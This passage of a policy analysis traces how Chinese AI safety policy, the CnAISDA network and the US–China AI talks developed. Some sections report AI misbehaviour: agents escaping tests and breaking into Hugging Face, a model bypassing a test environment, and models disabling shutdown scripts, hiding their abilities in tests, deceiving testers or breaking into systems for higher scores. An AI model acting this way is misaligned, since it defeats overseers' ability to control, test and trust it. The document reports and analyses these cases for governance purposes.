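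One of TC260's safeguards was to keep sensitive information about weapons out of training data. IDAIS participants made a similar proposal for biology seven months later, in London in April 2026, so if either group borrowed the idea from the other, the scientists borrowed it from the officials.

According to Sheehan and Singer, Yanqing Hong, a legal scholar and professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. But these were only a few of the nearly thirty risks in the document, which also covered unemployment and scientific ethics.

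### The 2026 Five-Year Plan

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 shows that AI had become much more important to the government, though mainly as a source of economic growth. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The new plan also includes a call to "explore" the development of AGI, which Gao had warned about. It is unclear which scientists advised on these passages.

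The plan also endorses "trigger-based regulation" for new industries. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, explained to DigiChina that regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly when concrete risks emerge. Despite the similar name, this differs from the "tripwires" that IDAIS participants proposed in Venice, which regulators would set in advance, for example at a model's ability to copy itself in a test. Under trigger-based regulation, they may wait until a problem is widespread and politically important, which could be too late if people can no longer stop an AI system.

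### Xi's speech and Framework 3.0

Xi raised human control of AI again in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the same passage he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a common Chinese complaint about American restrictions on technology. Lee reports that Xi used similar words about human control in Washington that September.

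The Shanghai speech contains another phrase whose similarity to the scientists' wording could mislead. Xi said that China provides "international public goods relating to AI", which resembles the title of the Venice statement, *AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The scientists meant protection from catastrophe, but Xi's examples were diplomatic projects, such as a United Nations resolution on building AI capacity and a new international organisation. The scientists also may not have originated the phrase. According to Sheehan, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of Chinese policy advisers had published a report on AI safety as "global public goods" two months before the Venice meeting.

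TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two specialist bodies that took part but no individual scientists. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models improve themselves recursively. In 2024, the committee had said it could not rule out a future loss of control. The 2026 framework calls for vigilance about whether AI's progress will exceed human foresight and control, and for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks.

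Recursive improvement was also the mechanism in Gao's paper, which appeared five years before the framework. An idea from the academic literature had thus reached an official document. The drafters could have learned about it from industry, though, since by 2026 Chinese companies were openly trying to build models that train themselves.

The wording of Framework 3.0 most clearly matches Xi's speech. A passage on preventing loss of control repeats his list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response almost word for word, and ends with his phrase about human control. The preface also refers to four "questions of the times" that Xi had posed in Shanghai. Because the experts were following Xi here, these passages are poor evidence of what they would have written on their own, although scientists may have advised his speechwriters.

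The meaning of *anquan* also remains broad in the framework, which lists both models that deceive their testers and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips as inherent *anquan* risks of AI. The framework describes promoting innovation as the "first priority".

### Did IDAIS statements inform Chinese policy?

In September 2024 Ya-Qin Zhang said that governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as "a critical and credible source of references". His remark appears in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an announcement by the organisers. The claim is probably true if it means only that officials read the statements and filed them, since participants had presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials in March.

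The stronger claim that the statements changed Chinese policy is harder to support. Zhang mentioned regulations as well as policies, but China's binding rules on generative AI dated from the summer of 2023, before IDAIS existed. Xi's initiative also came too early to reflect the statements. The Third Plenum decision came late enough but contains no recognisable IDAIS wording. TC260's first safety framework, published in the month of the Venice meeting, is the best candidate from that period, but IDAIS is only one of its several possible sources.

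A common idea can be weak evidence that drafters used a particular source, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 20% chance that the drafters used an IDAIS statement. If they did, they had a 90% chance of mentioning self-copying AI. If they did not, the chance was still 60%, because many other texts mention it. Finding the idea in the framework raises the analyst's estimate only to about 27%.

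IDAIS participants in Beijing demanded that countries pass an international AI audit before gaining access to global markets. No Chinese official document is known to contain that demand. The chance of finding it in the drafters' text might be 30% if they had used the IDAIS statement and 1% if they had not. Finding it would therefore raise the estimated probability that they used the statement to about 88%.

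The best evidence of a link came after Zhang's remark. Two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the research body under the industry ministry, signed the IDAIS statement on deception in July 2025. In February 2026 the academy added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI safety tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

The order of events is consistent with IDAIS having influenced the organisation's tests, and the two signatories could have carried ideas back to their colleagues. But they may have joined IDAIS because their organisation was already interested in these subjects, and TC260 had warned about deception in February 2024. Internal records of why the organisation changed its tests could show whether IDAIS played a part.

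Domestic advice has left clearer traces in official documents than IDAIS has. Xue's committee used the phrase about human control two years before Xi did, and two academicians lectured the Politburo. IDAIS may still have helped indirectly, by giving Chinese scientists arguments and confidence that they took into domestic meetings, but official documents would show almost no trace of that influence.

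### Other explanations for the change

China's wish to help make global rules explains some of the documents well. Xi presented his 2023 initiative at an international forum, and in his 2026 speech he celebrated a new China-led organisation for AI cooperation. Talking about human control helps China appear responsible in such settings.

Concern for foreign opinion explains the safety frameworks less well. TC260 published official English translations, but it released Framework 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly the following week. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. A government that cared only about foreign opinion would have had little reason to include so much technical detail in the frameworks.

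Concern for public order is a more persistent motive. The party's binding rules on AI have mostly dealt with political content, and the Third Plenum placed AI among threats to public safety. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. Chinese leaders could therefore dislike that prospect without accepting the scientists' other arguments.

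In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. He called for a "comprehensive security barrier", according to Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*. Chen was worried about an adversary's technology, which is a reason to strengthen China's defences but not necessarily to limit Chinese models.

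Progress in AI explains much of the timing of these changes. ChatGPT brought the subject to Chinese leaders' attention, and later models posed new dangers for officials to consider. Yuheng Wen, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), attributed the new emphasis of Framework 3.0 to AI agents, which had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

By 2026, officials could also point to real incidents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a British test environment. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that such incidents intensified the debate about immediate and existential dangers.

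TC260 gives unusually direct evidence that incidents influenced Chinese official documents. In a box on unexpected behaviour, it describes models that had disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their abilities during tests, or broken into outside systems to improve their scores. It attributes these examples to industry reports. Because officials named their source, the box has some of the value of Khrushchev's letter about the seismic stations, although the source this time was not a meeting of scientists.

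None of these incidents can explain the wording of 2021 or 2024, and ChatGPT cannot explain the 2021 norms. The scientists are the best explanation for why official texts included loss of control so early. Progress in AI and the incidents better explain why officials later treated it as urgent. The scientists' earlier work probably helped officials interpret the incidents, because it had already given them a description of what such behaviour might lead to.

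### Duties on developers

China imposes enforceable duties on AI companies, but they mainly concern content. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI took effect between March 2022 and August 2023. The CAC can enforce them closely. Sheehan told Colville he had heard from entrepreneurs that officials were constantly testing their models and changing what counted as unacceptable content.

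The generative AI rules also provide the best-documented case of Chinese experts changing a regulation, because the draft, the experts' suggestions and the final text are all public. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that would have required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Scholars held meetings and published specific amendments, and the final version in July included many of them, according to Singer and Sheehan. Companies such as Baidu lobbied for similar changes, so the changes can't be credited to the scholars alone. The scholars' advice also made the rules less strict for developers, whereas IDAIS signatories want stricter ones.

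The obligations in Chinese official documents are much weaker than their wording on catastrophic risk. TC260's February 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that copies itself, but the tests it prescribed dealt with ordinary content. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 without creating any new legal requirements, and that new guidelines for responding to AI emergencies mention risks from the most advanced models only briefly.

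The Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a danger, but it mentions no penalty for developers that fail to prevent it. The term would cover an agent that deletes a company's files by mistake, so the guidelines may have little to do with catastrophic risk.

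The safety frameworks could become binding through technical standards. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after the first framework, and some of the standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. TC260 also invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks ten days after Framework 2.0. Wen told state television that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory but gives regulators a "ruler" for measuring companies. A company that depends on the CAC's goodwill might follow the framework even without a legal duty.

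Other signs suggest that binding rules on loss of control are not imminent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official said China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, but in October the drafts under discussion still came from experts, not the government, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI also tests leading models, and in early 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

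## How Chinese scientists and advisers founded a national AI safety body

In February 2025, several Chinese scientists and advisers who take part in IDAIS launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, government-backed bodies responsible for reducing AI risks. The launch was a change in institutions as well as wording, though CnAISDA has no known power over Chinese AI companies.

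Singer and colleagues give the fullest account of CnAISDA's founding. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media articles and party documents. Interviews can reveal rumours and rivalries that officials never publish, but people close to a new organisation have reason to exaggerate its importance. The study came out in June 2025, so it covers only CnAISDA's first four months.

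### The British and American example

A delegation of Chinese academics attended the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes. The British institute planned to test, for example, whether AI models made it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. According to Singer and colleagues, the new institutes encouraged a small group of Chinese experts to set up one of their own.

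China soon had a practical reason to want a safety institute too. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department held the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, with ten founding members. China was not a member, though individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that observers could only speculate why. The organisers may have wanted to exclude China, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and not being invited. Either way, without an institute China had no obvious candidate for membership.

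### Rival bids in Beijing and Shanghai

The first public sign of a Chinese AI safety institute came in June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, joined a panel on AI safety, and several Chinese panellists responded to his comments with enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. A month later the Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety, which some observers took to mean that the government might create one.

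Several groups then tried to claim the role. One founded a safety institute in Shanghai in July, and Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in September. Websites also appeared that purported to represent a national institute. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in a September speech at the United Nations he showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". That is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, so the name was in use at least five months before the launch.

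Officials then said nothing for months. Singer and colleagues report that people seemed to be debating the new body's form, leadership and membership. They think a network appealed to the government because it could avoid choosing a winner. The network still left some bidders out, since neither the Shanghai group nor Zeng's Beijing institute appears on the list of members, though Zeng is involved through his other employer, the Institute of Automation.

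### The launch in Paris

Researchers at DigiChina found CnAISDA's website a few days before the launch. The site was only in English, many of its links were broken, and it named ten experts but no director.

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue chaired the event and Yao spoke. Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the summit, but the government delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*.

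The organisers' report, the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), suggests that catastrophic risk was not the event's main subject. Chinese speakers discussed legislation, standards and the uses of AI in farming and medicine. Yao mentioned risks only in general terms. The clearest warnings about losing control of advanced AI came from two foreign guests, Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs of a Canadian think tank.

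The text CnAISDA presented in Paris was more direct. It contained six proposals, including joint efforts to stop terrorists from using AI and a way to curb the spread of dangerous models. CnAISDA also called for a scientific consensus on "red lines" and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

Both terms appear in the statement from the IDAIS meeting in Venice five months earlier, which Yao, Xue and Fu attended. The dates, wording and people involved make IDAIS a likely source, more so than any Chinese government document. But the people who borrowed the ideas were themselves IDAIS participants, so the match shows that they brought the ideas into a government-backed body, not that officials accepted them. The Chinese version is also weaker, because it calls for early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds.

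### A network of eight institutions

CnAISDA's founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Tsinghua is the centre of the network and provides its address and telephone number.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is one of the industry ministry's two member bodies. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is a more surprising member because it had done little international work on AI policy. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent AI developers' interests.

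The name reflects a similar balance, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The founders may have wanted to emphasise safety to foreigners while reassuring a Chinese audience that development came first.

Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations, so a network is not a sign of weakness in itself. The comparison with Britain shows how little CnAISDA had of its own in 2025:

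| Feature | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government body | Network of existing institutions |
| Annual budget | £50 million | None of its own |
| Staff | More than 100 full-time | None of its own |
| Model testing | Tests advanced models itself | Left to member institutions |
| Main work | Testing, research and foreign contacts | Foreign contacts and advice to the government |

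CnAISDA's relationship with the Chinese government is unclear. Fu wrote that it had been "established with government support", and MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* called it semi-governmental. Singer and colleagues thought its sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency. The following month Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at that agency, became the first official to confirm publicly that the government supported CnAISDA. His remark about support fits their guess but doesn't show that the agency supervises CnAISDA, and nobody has publicly explained who does.

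### The Shanghai conference of 2025

As an early test of CnAISDA's domestic influence, Singer and colleagues proposed looking at how seriously China's leaders discussed the dangers of advanced AI at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and whether concrete commitments followed.

CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary session on development and safety at the conference. According to Concordia AI, it was the first main session to focus explicitly on safety. Xiaohui Yu, who heads CAICT, warned there that people could misuse AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Premier Li Qiang said at the opening ceremony that humans should always control AI, but the published summary of his speech differed little from the previous year's.

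The session also produced voluntary commitments for companies. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed an earlier version, which an industry alliance linked to CAICT published in December 2024. That version closely followed promises that AI developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May. The signatories agreed, among other things, to maintain safety teams, test their models and be open about how the models work.

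The 2025 version added a promise to take part in international discussions and broadened a research clause into a clause on preventing "frontier" risks. It did not define those risks, so a company could probably satisfy the clause without testing for loss of control.

Accounts of who signed the new version conflict. Concordia AI found a website that listed five new companies alongside the original 17. But *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by the same researchers as the interview study, reports that DeepSeek and some others did not join the second round. The website may have carried over the earlier signatures. The article also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul promises had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy in other countries too.

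The conference brought CnAISDA a larger audience and some new promises, but it placed no binding duties on developers. CnAISDA still had no staff, budget or Chinese-language website of its own afterward.

### Foreign contacts in 2026

CnAISDA's known activities in 2026 were mostly meetings with foreigners. On 6 March, its experts joined a meeting with the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, at Xue's Institute for AI International Governance, according to the institute's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026). These experts may have been employees of CnAISDA's member institutions.

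On 18 July CnAISDA held a private evening discussion during the World AI Conference. More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that Yao described three main dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and damage to people's ability to think. He was much more specific than he had been in Paris.

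The technical work presented that evening came from members. Yao described a Tsinghua team's progress on automated tests of advanced models, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety practices are. Participants also discussed how countries could recognise each other's safety standards. Britain could then accept a Chinese test without repeating it, but only if British officials trusted the method and the people who used it.

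Joint testing with the United States would be difficult. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. The list does not forbid conversation, but it is unclear when a technical discussion becomes a transfer of technology, which discourages both. Singapore has been a more willing partner and has worked with the academy to search AI systems for weaknesses. CnAISDA is not known to have joined the international network that first met without China.

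Governments also discuss AI with each other directly. Foreign ministry officials from China and Britain chaired the two governments' AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). CnAISDA's claim to represent China therefore applies to discussions with safety institutes, while diplomats still speak for the state.

### Who can test Chinese models?

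Paul Triolo, an American technology analyst who attended the 2026 conference, thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he says the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for testing models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute study which risks matter. China often spreads responsibility for a technology among overlapping bodies. If Triolo is right, CnAISDA's lack of powers matters less than whether any organisation in the group has them.

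There is little sign that any does. Triolo found no public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions. The laboratory also develops models, so it would sometimes have to judge its competitors. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT invites companies to register for its safety assessments. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register.

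CnAISDA's members also have different priorities. CAICT, a think tank, rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority in November 2025, according to Concordia AI, while Yao listed it among the three main dangers. The network can represent both views abroad, but it would have to choose between them if it began deciding which tests a model must pass.

In September 2026, nineteen months after CnAISDA's launch in Paris, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for quickly establishing a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He evidently did not think CnAISDA or its members already provided one. His call also suggests that the security ministry wants a part in any such system, and the ministry has far more power than CnAISDA, a network of universities and research bodies.

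### Fear of catastrophe or a seat abroad?

Singer and colleagues interpret CnAISDA both as a victory for a group of experts who had warned about catastrophic risk for years and as the Chinese government's "passport to important conversations" abroad. These interpretations are compatible. The experts may have wanted to prevent a disaster, while the officials who supported them wanted China to be represented.

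The founding text is good evidence of the experts' own views. By early 2025 governments were losing interest in catastrophic risk. France and India had just announced safety institutes without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, and US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". CnAISDA's founders chose to mention existential risk, though they could have talked about development and fairness if they had only wanted to be invited to meetings. Mentioning it may also have helped them appear a suitable partner for the British institute.

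CnAISDA's resources and powers are better evidence of the government's motives. To be represented abroad, China needed a name, an English website and respected experts, and CnAISDA had all three by its launch. A government mainly worried about catastrophe would also have needed people to test Chinese models and the authority to delay a dangerous one. The record up to late 2026 therefore fits the second reading better as an explanation for official support.

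Leaders' speeches are harder to interpret. Singer and colleagues suggested that Xi's warning about "unprecedented" risks in April 2025 might reflect the influence of CnAISDA's founders. But the expert who lectured the Politburo that day was Nanning Zheng, whose university is not a founding member. Three months later, Zheng told the Shanghai conference that AI that trained itself could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". His lecture is at least as plausible a source of the leadership's concern as the founders' influence.

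In July 2026 Xi used the phrase "loss of control" specifically about AI. DigiChina knew of no earlier instance. Triolo considered Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, heard from people close to Chinese regulators that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information. He expected proposals on loss of control to make little progress and thought cooperation against criminals and terrorists had a better chance.

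AI Frontiers argues that a new domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence of concern among China's leaders than another speech. For example, the government could require DeepSeek or Alibaba to let a CnAISDA member test a new model before release. Such a rule would burden Chinese companies and do little for China's standing abroad, so the government would be unlikely to adopt it just for the sake of representation.

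## Unofficial experts and the official US–China talks on AI

Unofficial experts from the United States and China began discussing AI and national security in 2019, more than four years before their governments held formal talks on the subject. Some knew officials well and could pass ideas to them, but no academician appears in public accounts of either government's delegation. The official talks lapsed after one meeting in 2024 and resumed in 2026, mainly because a new AI model had alarmed both governments.

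### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution runs its Track II dialogue on AI and national security with Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua University. The participants who have spoken publicly about it are mostly specialists in security and foreign policy. On the American side, Ryan Hass helped run a state visit by Xi while working in government, and R. David Edelman spent years in a United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity. Edelman's Chinese counterpart is Qian Xiao, the deputy director of Fu's centre.

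The dialogue's public outputs are more modest than IDAIS's statements. In December 2020 Fu and John Allen, then president of Brookings, wrote about it in the magazine *Noema* and called for limits on weapons that use AI. In 2024 the two institutions published work on a glossary of AI terms, much as CISAC had compiled a nuclear glossary with Chinese scientists.

In the Brookings podcast, Edelman said that officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of every problem, so outside experts in Track II dialogues do that work and look for policies that both governments might accept. The governments can then adopt the ideas or deny any connection with them. Edelman hoped that Track II gave officials better ideas than they would otherwise have, but said it could never claim more access than official talks. Hass added that progress had been uneven and that some meetings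 seemed to achieve nothing.

Neither man claimed in the podcast that the dialogue had caused the Geneva talks or the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, goes further and credits Track II with making the nuclear statement possible.

The total number of US–China Track II dialogues on AI is hard to establish because many are private. Publicly known ones include IDAIS, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and several that Samm Sacks joined in the summer of 2026. An idea that officials later adopted could therefore have come from any of several groups, including undisclosed ones.

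### Why the Geneva talks stalled

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation to the AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the American team as technical experts who faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China's science ministry, internet regulator and other agencies took part in a supporting role.

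Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the meeting partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done. The Americans wanted a specialised discussion of AI risks. Because the two delegations had different aims, the conversation moved to politics and trade. China's official account recorded a protest against American restrictions on its AI industry, which include export controls on advanced chips.

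Asia Society, by contrast, says the Geneva talks sorely lacked expertise. The two accounts probably reflect different standards. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy, so they were more technical than regional diplomats, but neither ran an organisation that tests AI models.

Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda. His account is some evidence against a large role for Track II. Experts at Brookings and Tsinghua had been talking for more than four years before the meeting and could have warned each government about what the other wanted, but any such warnings made little difference. The experts' dialogue may still have helped persuade the two governments that AI was worth discussing, though they agreed to talk a year after the release of ChatGPT, when many governments were taking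 up the subject.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (April 2025) described the results of the official talks as modest. There was no second round under Biden. One person who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks recalled its attitude as "far more laissez-faire", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In explaining why the talks did not continue, Asia Society puts more weight on staffing, because the Geneva talks had depended on diplomats and White House staff rather than a permanent technical body. The new administration's lack of interest is the simpler explanation, since a president who wanted the talks could have appointed people to run them.

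### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, attributes this agreement to the Geneva meeting, while Shanahan credits the unofficial dialogues. The Geneva meeting and the unofficial dialogues both came before the agreement, so the dates are consistent with either claim.

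The wording, however, seems to have come from earlier US policy. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar promise. The statement therefore did not change the American position, and anyone who claims that unofficial experts influenced it has to explain why China agreed to it.

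MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already had its own reasons to keep humans in control, and that neither made its restraint depend on the other's. On this view, officials negotiated only when and how to announce a policy that both countries already followed. Track II experts could have helped by finding out whether China would accept the wording of the announcement. According to Sarah Beran, officials used Track II this way before the military talks resumed in 2023, but she was not describing the nuclear statement.

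IDAIS is a less likely source. Its five red lines do not mention the command of nuclear weapons, and most of its signatories are AI researchers with no special knowledge of the subject.

The nuclear statement was a change in wording that left many practical questions open. For example, it does not specify whether AI may analyse the radar data used to warn a president of an incoming attack. A person would still make the decision, but might base it on an AI system's mistake. Chenghao Sun, a researcher at Fu's centre, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. In May 2026 he proposed that the two countries agree on detailed red lines and bring in the other nuclear powers.

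### The meetings of 2026

Official interest returned in the spring of 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. A month later a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an American newspaper report that the US and Chinese leaders might launch official AI talks at their summit in Beijing. The ministry had no information to give, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

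Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Jiakun Guo, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Asia Society notes that Washington did not issue a matching statement. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks one of the summit's three most important achievements and said they could begin within four to eight weeks.

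They took about eighteen weeks. In early September, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue. On 20 September, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Trade took up most of the agenda, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devoted one sentence to AI. According to the Associated Press, Bessent gave reporters more detail, saying that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents that could affect national security.

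Later that week in Washington, Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of them, which are almost identical. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text kept the usual term. Both governments promised the "next exchange" for November, which suggests that they regarded the New York meeting as the first. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

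On 10 November Bessent set out his plans for the dialogue in a speech in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met again nine days later at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi called for coordination on its risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, but how far is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent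 says* (2026) quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to a "major military operation".

The difference matters for automatic weapons. A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, and some can already fire without human approval. The first version of the agreement would seem to prohibit this for systems that use AI, but the second probably would not. Without a text from both governments, outsiders cannot tell which version Xi accepted.

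If the dialogue's November meeting took place, it seems to have been part of the summit, since neither government is known to have announced a separate session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Who sat on the delegations

No public account of these meetings names an academician on either side. A scientist could have attended as an aide, particularly in Geneva, where China's science ministry took part. But the known leaders of the talks were diplomats, White House staff and, in 2026, economic officials.

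Bessent was chosen as negotiator more for political reasons than for his expertise. Trump had put him in charge of trade negotiations with China, and the AI dialogue grew out of them. Asia Society notes that the Treasury does not usually have a major role in AI policy and that Bessent has only a small staff working on it. In July MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Communist Party's top body. They warned that sending a senior politician without technical colleagues could repeat the mismatch in Geneva.

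Both governments have what Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to test advanced models are usually not the people who decide what happens to those models. In the United States, most of the expertise is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests leading companies' models under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In China, CnAISDA and its member institutions also have technical knowledge but no known regulatory power.

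Chinese academicians such as Yao could help fill this gap by advising their government's negotiators. They may be doing so in private, but nothing published about the 2026 talks mentions it.

### The incident channel

The incident channel is meant to stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Xiao had warned of this danger in May. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into the computers of a Chinese hospital group. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers and see that it is spreading faster than any human hacker could manage. They might conclude that the US government had ordered it, and prepare to respond in kind.

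A message could prevent this, but only if several things happened quickly. The company would have to notice the escape and tell its government. American officials would then have to admit the problem to a rival, and perhaps explain how to stop the agent. Chinese officials would have to believe them, even though a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message.

The governments have not explained how they would deal with these problems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

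Several unofficial experts had proposed something similar before Bessent did. The Venice statement from IDAIS called for incident reporting in 2024. In an article on 12 May 2026, Xiao listed a channel for AI incidents as one area where narrow cooperation was possible. Two days earlier, however, a senior American official had told reporters that the White House wanted a communication channel for AI like those it already had in other areas. This comparison suggests that existing hotlines were the model. Xiao's article came too late to be the source, although she or her colleagues may have raised the idea with Americans in earlier private meetings.

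### Non-state actors in London and Washington

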